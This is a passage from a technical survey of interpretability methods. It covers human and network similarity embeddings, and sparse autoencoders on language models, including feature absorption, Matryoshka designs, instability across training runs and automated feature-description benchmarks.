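A later embedding, built from 4.7 million choices, has 66 dimensions. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* gives "red", "round" and "animal-related" as examples. It also notes that participants saw only one photograph of each object, so if the apple in the picture was red, the embedding represents apples in general as red. Researchers have since extended the method beyond objects. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions for 600 images of materials, and *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human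 Actions* applies the method to 768 videos of actions, using about 1.25 million choices by 6,036 participants.

### Odd-one-out choices by neural networks

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) applied the same task to VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs, using 24,102 images of the 1,854 objects. For each set of three images, they calculated the pairwise dot products between the network's activations in its second-to-last layer and took the image outside the most similar pair as the network's odd one out. They then learned one embedding from 20 million of these simulated choices and another from the 4.7 million human choices.

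The network's embedding has 70 dimensions and captures 84 per cent of the variance in similarity between images. The human embedding has 68 dimensions and captures 83 per cent. Some of the remaining human variance is noise in people's choices, and the embedding captures 91 per cent of the variance that any model could explain. The network has no such noise, so its remaining 16 per cent is information about similarity that the 70 dimensions leave out.

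To find out what the network's dimensions mean, Mahner and colleagues showed 12 people the images with the highest values in each dimension and asked for labels. The answers included food, technology, softness, roundness and "green". Two experts also classified the dimensions of both the human and network embeddings as semantic, visual, mixed or unclear. They classified only about 7 per cent of the human dimensions and 9 per cent of the network's as unclear. Semantic dimensions dominated the human embedding, while far more of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. In independent ratings, the network's dimensions were less interpretable overall than the human ones.

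Du and colleagues (2025) report a closer match for language models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about the same 1,854 objects from a language model and from a model that also processes images, and derived a 66-dimensional embedding from each model's choices. They found that the dimensions were interpretable and that the objects group by meaning much as they do in the human embedding.

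### Below the top of the ranking

Almost all of these tests check only the items with the highest values. In SPINE, a dimension that just meets its target with values of 0 and 1 is active for 2,250 of the 15,000 training words, and the judges see four of them. The dimension could pass even if the other 2,246 had nothing in common. The intruder also comes from the bottom half of the ranking, so people never have to distinguish a strongly active word from a moderately active one.

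*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) argues that the intrusion test shows only whether a dimension is interpretable, not how interpretable it is. It proposes comparing the words at both ends of each dimension with ready-made categories and averaging the scores over all dimensions. A large category allows many more words to be compared than the four in the intrusion test, but a dimension that matches no category will score badly even if readers find it clear.

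The intrusion test also scores each dimension separately, so an embedding with 1,000 copies of one clear dimension would get a perfect score even though it would contain almost no information about most words. Prouteau and colleagues suspect that SINr-NR's 4,708 dimensions are partly redundant, which could explain why judges sometimes found that the intruder also fitted with the other words.

In a study by Mahner and colleagues, a network's dimensions looked clearer than they were. The researchers first checked the dimensions' labels in three ways. The parts of an image that a dimension responded to, shown in heat maps, fitted its label. So did new images generated to have the highest possible value on that dimension. Changing the colour, shape or background of objects mostly had the expected effects. But a direct comparison with human dimensions showed that the network only approximates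 them, and that its dimensions lack the consistency one would expect if each stood for a specific property.

The generated pictures were unlikely to reveal this, because they are designed to show only the extreme end of a dimension. For example, a dimension's top images might all be animals even though it has higher values for a fur coat than for a fish. Those images would all support the label "animal", and the mistake would appear only in a comparison that included the fish and the coat.

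Hebart and colleagues came closest to testing the whole range of values on a dimension. They asked people to rate objects along the dimensions, which requires judging moderate values as well as extreme ones, and then accurately predicted the similarity of the objects from these ratings alone. This is a more demanding test than naming a dimension from its best examples, since people who had misunderstood a dimension would have rated many of the objects wrongly.

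## Sparse autoencoders on language models: what the sparsity penalty does

At each layer, a language model computes an embedding, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The individual dimensions of activations are often uninterpretable, so researchers commonly use sparse autoencoders to interpret them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature will represent one concept. The sparsity penalty makes features more selective, but it can also produce features that don't represent the concepts they appear to.

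### Why single neurons fail as units

A neuron is one unit of the network, and its values over all inputs form one dimension. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The activation for a token is the sum of the directions of all the concepts present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

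Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent three concepts, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron has a non-zero value for all three concepts. Rotating the axes could separate the two communities in the four-node graph, but it cannot give each concept its own axis here, because there are three concepts and only two axes.

The activation still identifies the concept if only one is present at a time. The dot product of the activation with A is 1 if the concept present is A and −0.5 if it is B or C, so a positive result identifies A. But if all three are present, their directions add up to zero, and the activation is the same as if none were present. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so their directions can be much closer to right angles and interfere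 less.

This account assumes one direction per concept, which may not suit every concept. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions a group of features for the days of the week that together form a circle.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Leask and colleagues trace the use of sparse autoencoders on network activations to two papers from 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken and colleagues and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by Cunningham and colleagues. The idea is close to the sparse coding of word embeddings, but an encoder now computes the weights directly:

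$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{enc}x + b^{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{dec} f(x) + b^{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $f(x)$ contains one number for each feature, which is zero if the feature is inactive. The function $\sigma$ removes negative values and, in some versions, small positive ones. Each column of $W^{dec}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. (Many papers call a learned feature a "latent" and keep "feature" for the concept it should represent.)

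In the two-neuron example, the encoder can use A, B and C as its rows. The input A then gives the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns A exactly.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{aux},$$

where $S$ penalises codes with too much activity and the last term, which some versions leave out, revives dead features. The original choice for $S$ is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the feature values. As in NNSE, a limit on the length of the directions, here fixed at one, keeps training from evading the penalty.

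The L1 penalty is known to shrink feature values. If a single concept is present with strength $a$, the autoencoder minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $f$ is the feature's value, and the minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a concept of strength 1 gets the value 0.9, and any concept weaker than 0.1 gets the value 0. Later versions avoid this shrinkage by limiting the number of active features, called L0, instead of penalising their values.

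| Version | Which features stay active | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | All those with a positive value | Shrinks the values |
| TopK | The $k$ largest for each token | Same number for simple and complex tokens |
| BatchTopK | The largest across a batch of tokens, $k$ per token on average | Needs a fixed threshold after training, so that a token's code doesn't depend on the rest of the batch |
| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold learned for each feature | Reaching a chosen sparsity takes costly tuning |

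### What becomes of decomposability

The decoder's output is a sum with one term for each active feature, so a reader can explain each term separately. In this respect sparse autoencoders suit decomposability better than the neurons do, but they need many more explanations. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. The largest autoencoder has 98,304 features, of which about 44 are active for the average token, so the average feature is active for about one token in 2,240. The smallest has 768 features, of which 35 are active, so its average feature is active for one token in 22.

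A feature is also more complicated to explain than a dimension, because the encoder determines when it is active and the decoder determines what it adds to the reconstruction. An explanation based on the inputs that activate a feature covers only the encoder's part, which can differ from the decoder's.

The sum of the features only approximates the activation. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reconstruction from a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 features, 40 of them active per token, explains 72 per cent of the variance in the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Even perfect explanations of all 65,536 features would leave out the other 28 per cent.

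### Feature absorption

Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that a feature in a small autoencoder may split into several in a larger one. In an example of theirs that Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Splitting isn't necessarily a problem, since each new feature may be easy to understand. But in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a more damaging form, in which a general feature remains but doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover.

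Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for the word "short". The activation for "short" is $s + t$, since the word always starts with S, and the activation for "sun" contains $s$ without $t$. An autoencoder can represent this in two ways:

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 on "sun" | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 1 on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 on "short" | 1 | 1 |
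| Direction that feature 2 adds | $t$ | $s + t$ |
| Reconstruction of "short" | $s + t$ | $s + t$ |
| Active features on "short" | 2 | 1 |

The reconstruction is perfect either way, but absorption needs one fewer active feature. Chanin and colleagues prove that the L1 penalty favours it, using a number $\delta$ that runs from 0 for separate features to 1 for full absorption. The encoder for feature 1 looks for $s - \delta t$, and the decoder for feature 2 adds $t + \delta s$. On "short", feature 1 then has the value $1 - \delta$ and feature 2 has the value 1. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is, the expected penalty is

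$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10},$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises.

The proof allows the direction $t + \delta s$ to grow longer than one, which standard training does not allow. With a direction of length one, feature 2 needs the value $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, under full absorption. Absorption then still lowers the penalty, but by less. If $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20, the penalty is 0.30 for separate features, 0.25 for full absorption in the proof, and 0.27 for full absorption with the length fixed at one.

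Chanin and colleagues used the same probabilities in a toy experiment with four concepts in 50 dimensions. The autoencoder recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only with a more general one, the feature for the general concept became inactive whenever the specific concept was present.

Further experiments showed that absorption also occurs when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general feature still responded when both occurred, but with a value of 0.67 instead of 1. A BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty, also learned absorption. With a fixed number of active features, absorbing one concept frees a place for another, which improves the reconstruction.

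### Absorption in real language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a task with known answers, identifying a token's first letter. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the activations and found the feature closest to the probe. Most of their tests used Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 models.

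In one of these autoencoders, feature 6510 looks like a clear "starts with S" feature, with an F1 of 0.81 as a classifier for that property. However, it is inactive on "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead. Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

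Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this contribution. They prompted the model for the first letter of "short" and set one feature at a time to zero. Zeroing feature 1085 reduced the correct letter's score, relative to the average wrong letter's, far more than zeroing any other feature. This effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 before zeroing it. The model therefore uses a feature that anyone would label "short" to identify the word's first letter.

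They count a token as a case of absorption if three conditions hold:

1. The probe classifies the token correctly, but all the main features for that letter are inactive.
2. The feature whose removal does most damage points slightly in the probe's direction, with a cosine above 0.025.
3. Its effect exceeds that of the next feature by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. The measure is conservative because it excludes cases where the main feature is weakly active or where several features share the absorbed direction. Chanin and colleagues still found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate rose with the number of features and with sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues used the same method and found a rate of 0.49 for the BatchTopK autoencoder described above.

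The tokens a feature misses are hard to notice from its strongest examples, which people usually use to interpret it. The top examples of feature 6510 would all start with S, and it could get a perfect score on a test like word intrusion. Chanin and colleagues found that very sparse autoencoders tend to learn first-letter features with high precision and low recall. The tokens that activate such a feature do start with its letter, but many tokens with that letter don't activate it. Top examples include only tokens that activate the feature, so they can reveal its precision but not its recall.

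Absorption also shows that code sparsity and explanation sparsity can conflict. A correct explanation of feature 6510 must be "starts with S, except for 'short' and the other absorbed words", and a correct explanation of feature 1085 must mention spelling as well as the word. Using fewer features per token makes both explanations longer and dependent on the rest of the dictionary, since feature 6510 would mean something else without feature 1085. Lipton had warned of the same dependence in his example of vaccination and flu risk.

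### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues try to prevent absorption by changing the training objective. Their Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, contain several dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest consists of the first 2,048 features, the next of the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Each must reconstruct the activation using only its own features:

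$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features.

The example of "short" shows why this helps. Suppose the "starts with S" feature is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" feature is only in a larger one. If the general feature is active on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs $s$ but not $t$, so the squared error is 1. If it is inactive, the small dictionary reconstructs neither, and the error is 2. Absorption still saves an active feature, but it now increases the reconstruction error. This helps only if the two features enter at different sizes. If both are in the same dictionaries, absorption does not increase the error, as before.

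The table compares the two kinds of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, both with 65,536 features and an average of 40 active per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct their input slightly less accurately than other designs and take about 50 per cent longer to train. Their features did better in tests that remove one concept and check whether others stay intact. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, Matryoshka autoencoders improved or held steady on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse.

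Bussmann and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a language model, write explanations for 1,000 features and then use those explanations to predict when each feature would be active. Matryoshka and BatchTopK features scored about the same even though their absorption rates differ by a factor of ten, so a good score on this test evidently does not rule out absorption.

Nested dictionaries may bring back a related problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder with fewer features than there are concepts merges concepts that often occur together. They attribute this to the reconstruction loss, not the sparsity penalty. The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka autoencoder is narrow by design, so it should be especially prone to such merging. The same paper proposes a modified Matryoshka design to address this. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka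 Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training also does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Are features the smallest units?

Many researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible units. They tested completeness with a method they call stitching, which moves features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. A feature that improves the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction carries new information, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there.

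Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 autoencoder, 657 had no close match among the 768 features of the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller autoencoder have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller autoencoder therefore misses some concepts altogether. The error kept falling as the autoencoders grew, from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, and no size tested gave a complete list of features.

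Larger dictionaries also contain features for combinations of concepts that smaller ones represent separately. With three colours and three shapes, six features can represent every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine features such as "blue square" need only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, even if the network represents colour and shape independently.

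To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta" autoencoder represents each of 49,152 GPT-2 features using about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The parts of the Albert Einstein feature include scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Absorption would produce the last of these, since a feature for one name can take over the direction for its first letter.

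Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence that many features are not the smallest units, but weaker evidence about what the smallest units are. The parts explain only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and they may be combinations too, because the second autoencoder is also trained to be sparse. Some of the parts look doubtful. For example, those of the Android operating system feature include Californian cities.

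### Choosing the wrong sparsity level

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a correct number of active features, and that an autoencoder with any other number learns the wrong features. Researchers usually treat this number as a free choice, lowering it to make the code easier to read or raising it to make the code more accurate.

Suppose an autoencoder may use only one feature for an input that contains concept A, and concept B appears in 60 per cent of those inputs. A feature that points along A alone misses B whenever B is present, so its average squared error is 0.6. A feature that points along A + 0.6B has a squared error of 0.16 when B is present and 0.36 when B is absent, which averages 0.24. The mixed feature reconstructs the inputs better, although it represents neither concept correctly.

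A test of this used artificial data with 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with 11 concepts present on average. An autoencoder with 11 active features learned all the concepts, and one with 18 still learned many of them. With five, every feature was a mixture of concepts, yet the autoencoder's reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true concepts and also limited to five active features. Researchers commonly compare autoencoders by reconstruction at a given sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct one.

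Mixtures also form when concepts rarely occur together, but the feature for one then contains a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a feature for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter". Such mixtures are also hard to undo. An autoencoder that started with 20 active features and gradually moved to 11 learned the correct concepts, but one that started with two still had many wrong concepts at the end.

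Nobody knows the correct number of active features for a real language model, so they propose estimating it from the decoder. Features that contain the same concepts point in similar directions, so the average cosine similarity between features, ignoring sign, should be lowest at the correct number. This was true in the artificial data. On Gemma-2-2B, the number their method selects is also the one that performs best on probing tasks, which test how well a few features can identify a known concept. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders are too sparse.

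The argument assumes a definite set of true concepts, which the artificial data have by construction. If a language model's concepts form a hierarchy, the number of concepts depends on how finely one divides them. The first-letter experiments also suggest that one sparsity setting may not suit every concept. Chanin and colleagues found that rare letters such as Z did best at the sparsest setting, and other letters with about 30 to 50 active features.

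### Retraining gives different features

Sparsity does not determine the choice of directions in a large dictionary, although the first section used it to choose axes that the dot product leaves undetermined. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one run with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They count a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors are both matched to the same feature in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

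For Pythia-160M, a small language model, only 42 per cent of about 32,000 features were shared between runs, and for Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, only 30 per cent of about 131,000 were. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one run had no match in the other eight.

Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain the features and scored how well each explanation identified the inputs that activate its feature. Shared features scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well, so the unshared features are not just noise. One of them, with a score of 0.865, responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its match in the other run responds to fragments of longer words, so a person who had only that run would not learn about the first feature.

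Agreement between runs fell as the number of features or the number of active features grew, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Stability does not guarantee correctness, because reducing the number of active features makes two runs more alike but, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument, can also make both wrong.

### Identifiable autoencoders

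In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when two training runs must agree. They call an autoencoder identifiable if independent runs give nearly the same directions and codes, apart from the order and sign of the features. Two runs with the same directions can still give different codes. In the two-neuron example, A + B equals −C, so if features can take negative values, the same dictionary can represent one activation in two ways.

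They rule out such cases with a condition from signal processing. For a dictionary $D$ and a sparse code $z$, it requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

with a small $\delta$, so that a code and its reconstruction have nearly the same length. The code for A + B has a squared length of 2, but the sum itself has a squared length of 1, so the dictionary fails unless $\delta$ is at least 0.5. Checking every combination of features is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations that occur in the data. They prove that, if the data are varied enough and the reconstruction error is small, two runs must then nearly agree.

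Their design changes a TopK autoencoder in three steps. It allows negative values, adds a penalty for violating the condition, and replaces the simple encoder with one that refines its answer five times. On artificial data, all three together raised the overlap between the active features of two runs from 0.11 to 0.997. The results on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and 40 active, were mixed:

| | Reconstruction error | Overlap of active features | Difference between codes | Similarity of directions |
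|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.813 |
| With negative values | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.873 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.858 |
| With the refined encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.797 |

Overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. With 40 active features in each run, an overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 are the same, and 0.631 means about 31. Allowing negative values improves stability the most, and the penalty then reverses some of that gain. The full design has the lowest reconstruction error and a smaller difference between codes than TopK, but its runs agree less on which features are active, which is what matters for an explanation. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the refined encoder.

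Negative values also make features harder to explain, because each then has two ends, like a rotated word dimension.

### Softer sparsity limits

The TopK rule sets how many features are active, but it puts no direct pressure on those that narrowly miss selection. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) adds a mild penalty on the feature values before selection. One version penalises the features that the rule rejects for an input, so that each feature is either among the strongest or close to zero. The other penalises the sum of the values divided by the Euclidean length of the code. This ratio is 2 for the values (1, 1, 1, 1) and 1 for (2, 0, 0, 0), so the penalty favours concentrating activity on a few features without reducing the overall strength.

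Both penalties were tested on three image models, with 8,192 features and 32, 64 or 128 active. The main measure, the monosemanticity score, is higher when the images that activate a feature resemble each other more. With 32 active features, the first penalty raised the score for CLIP on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, from 0.498 to 0.526, while the share of variance explained stayed at about 77 per cent. For a network trained to classify images, it raised the score from 0.346 to 0.474. The second penalty usually improved the score less, but it made reconstruction depend less on using the same number of active features as in training.

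These gains may not carry over to the problems found in language models. The monosemanticity score measures whether the images that activate a feature belong together, but not whether the feature is active on all the images it should cover. A dog feature that never activated on poodles could score as well as one that did, or better. The score also rose in nearly every setting as the number of active features fell, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too few active features corrupt the whole dictionary. Testing the new penalties for absorption would require a task with known answers, like the first-letter task.

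## Testing whether features can be understood

People can judge a few hundred dimensions of a word embedding, but a single sparse autoencoder may have 65,536 features. Researchers therefore use language models for most of the judging. One model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of it. Another model uses only the description to predict where the feature will be active. The description is scored on how accurate these predictions are, and researchers usually take a high score as a sign that the feature represents one understandable concept.

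### How automated description works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the method at OpenAI for the neurons of GPT-2. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe the procedure in detail:

1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts of 64 tokens on which the neuron is most active, with its activity on each token scaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes a description.
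2. GPT-4 reads the description and some new excerpts, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

Correlation ignores scale, so predicting 0, 0, 8, 0 when the true values are 0, 0, 4, 0 gives a perfect score of 1. Even so, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, most of these well-explained neurons are not very interesting, and the method relates a neuron's activity only to the text, not to the neuron's effects. A neuron that is active on full stops might cause later layers to capitalise the next word or might help to count sentences, and its description would be the same in either case.

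Cunningham and colleagues later applied the method to sparse autoencoders and found that features scored higher than neurons or random directions. This was important early evidence for sparse autoencoders, so it matters what the scores measure.

Most researchers now use two cheaper tests from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). In detection, the predicting model reads whole texts and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The research group EleutherAI, which developed the tests, estimates that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features costs about $1,300, compared with $200,000 for earlier methods. It also reports that the descriptions resemble human-written ones. Zhang and Wang cite a correlation of 0.61 between the cheaper scores and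 the original one, so each accounts for only about 37 per cent of the variation in the other.

Detection tests often use equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, which can hide the fact that a description is too broad. Suppose a feature is active in one text out of 1,000, and its description fits every text where the feature is active but also 2 per cent of the others. On a test with 50 texts of each kind, the predicting model will get about 99 out of 100 right. But in a collection of 100,000 texts, the description fits about 2,100 and the feature is active in only 100 of them, so the description is wrong for about 95 per cent of the texts it fits.

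### Five criteria for a set of features

Automated description, like the word intrusion test, scores each feature separately and so misses duplicates. Zhang and Wang derive criteria for the whole set from its purpose, which is to provide the units for explaining a model's behaviour. Ideally, each concept has exactly one feature and each feature represents exactly one concept. The following table shows four concepts and four features with every possible fault:

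| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes | | |
| Plural | | | yes | |
| French | | | yes | |
| Irony | | | | |

Colour has two features, which violates non-redundancy, and irony has none, which violates completeness. Feature 3 represents two concepts, so it isn't monosemantic, and feature 4 is dead. Zhang and Wang express the same conditions with two mappings, one from features to concepts and one from concepts to features. Both must be injective, meaning no two items share a target, and surjective, meaning every target is reached.

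These four criteria can all be met only if the dictionary is the right size. With three features for four concepts, either one concept has no feature or one feature represents two concepts. With five features, either one is dead or two represent the same concept. Nobody knows the right size for a real language model.

The fifth criterion, sparsity, is that few features should be active for any one input. The mappings do not guarantee this, because even a perfect one-to-one match would allow thousands of features to be active at once. Each feature would be clear, but nobody could take in an explanation with thousands of terms. Zhang and Wang therefore justify sparsity by the limits of the reader. Researchers who train autoencoders usually rely on sparsity to find the right features, but the absorption experiments showed that it can also produce the wrong ones.

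This criterion concerns code sparsity, which Zhang and Wang distinguish from selectivity, which they call feature-wise sparsity. They warn that researchers sometimes confuse the two. They also point out that counting active features can mislead when many are barely active. If two features have the values 10 and 5 and fifty others have 0.1 each, 52 features are active, but two account for 75 per cent of the total activity. Their benchmark therefore also reports how many features it takes to reach 75 and 95 per cent of the total activity.

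Completeness and comprehensibility conflict in practice, especially in small autoencoders. Zhang and Wang compared 246 public autoencoders and measured completeness by how well the language model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations. The more complete autoencoders tended to have lower description scores, with a correlation of −0.66 overall and −0.88 among those with about 4,000 features.

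### Dominance and the ranking test

An average over all features gives a rarely used feature the same weight as one that is active all the time. Zhang and Wang instead group features by their dominance, which is a feature's share of the total activity on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three features are active with the values 6, 3 and 1, their shares of the total activation are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A feature's mean dominance is its average share over all inputs. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features together have a median share of 7.8 per cent, and over 30 per cent in some autoencoders.

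Dominance rises with sparsity, as it did in 17 of the 18 combinations of size and design among autoencoders for GPT-2 Small. Zhang and Wang suggest that a stricter sparsity limit may suppress minor features instead of splitting broad ones into finer concepts. For example, if a broad feature has the value 2 and eighteen others have the value 1, the broad feature's share of the total is 10 per cent. Removing ten of the others doubles its share to 20 per cent without making it more specific.

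Their test is called DAME, for Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation, and works as follows:

1. Rank the features by mean dominance, divide them into four quarters, and pick 20 features from each.
2. For each feature, give a language model the 20 texts with the highest activity and ask for a description of at most 15 words.
3. Sort other texts into groups with high, medium and low activity.
4. Show a language model the description and one text from each group, without the activity values, and ask it to rank the three texts by activity.
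5. Repeat this 20 times and count how often the whole order is right.

Three texts can be ordered in six ways, so random guessing is right 16.7 per cent of the time. Ranking reveals errors that a yes-or-no test misses. Using 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang compared each correct description with one that swapped the high-activity and medium-activity texts. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. Yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22, because each feature is active on both kinds of text.

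A feature that responds to a single concept can still get a low ranking score if the strength of its response varies for reasons that 15 words cannot convey. Zhang and Wang accept that a good score is evidence of monosemanticity but not proof, since the score doesn't measure how many concepts activate a feature.

The test also leaves out rare features, because a feature must be active in at least 80 texts to qualify. With the settings Zhang and Wang describe as typical, they scan 1,600 texts of 16 tokens each, so a feature must be active in 5 per cent of the texts. In an autoencoder with 65,536 features, 50 of them active per token, the average feature would be active only about 20 times in the 25,600 tokens. At that size, even the features in the "least dominant" quarter are active far more often than average.

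### Results for the most dominant features

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 autoencoders. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8 per cent on average, and the other three quarters scored 64.1 per cent. The table shows the results for each autoencoder design in per cent. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and P-anneal gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training.

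| Design | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Most dominant minus the other three | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 69.9 | −5.9 | −1.11 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.6 | −5.1 | −0.78 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | 66.5 | −4.0 | −0.59 |
| P-anneal | 67.1 | 72.3 | −3.2 | −0.44 |
| Standard (L1) | 60.5 | 62.1 | −1.1 | −0.22 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | 58.0 | +1.1 | not significant |
| Gated | 60.8 | 60.6 | +1.7 | not significant |

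The overall gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only one extra correct ranking in about 43, and more than a third of the autoencoders show no gap. Cohen's d, which compares a difference with the spread of the data, is −0.28, where researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The gap is substantial for BatchTopK and TopK, where it reaches five or six points. Zhang and Wang's claim that dominant features are "systematically" less interpretable fits those two designs better than the whole collection.

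Several checks support the finding. The gap remained when descriptions could be longer, when the features compared were active equally often, and when a much stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote or judged descriptions for six of the autoencoders. Another check used 105 autoencoders trained on artificial data with 128 known concepts, so it didn't need a language model as a judge. In 71 of these, the dominant features were significantly less tied to a single concept.

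The artificial data also help explain the two exceptions. Zhang and Wang suspect that their JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders show no deficit because the default settings leave too many features active (a median of 691 for JumpReLU). When they controlled sparsity directly, all 15 JumpReLU autoencoders showed the deficit, but only 3 of the 15 Gated ones did, so the default settings probably don't fully explain the Gated result.

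Zhang and Wang describe the dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only activity inside the autoencoder. The features with the largest share of that activity may not be the ones that most affect the model's output.

### Near-duplicates and feature sharding

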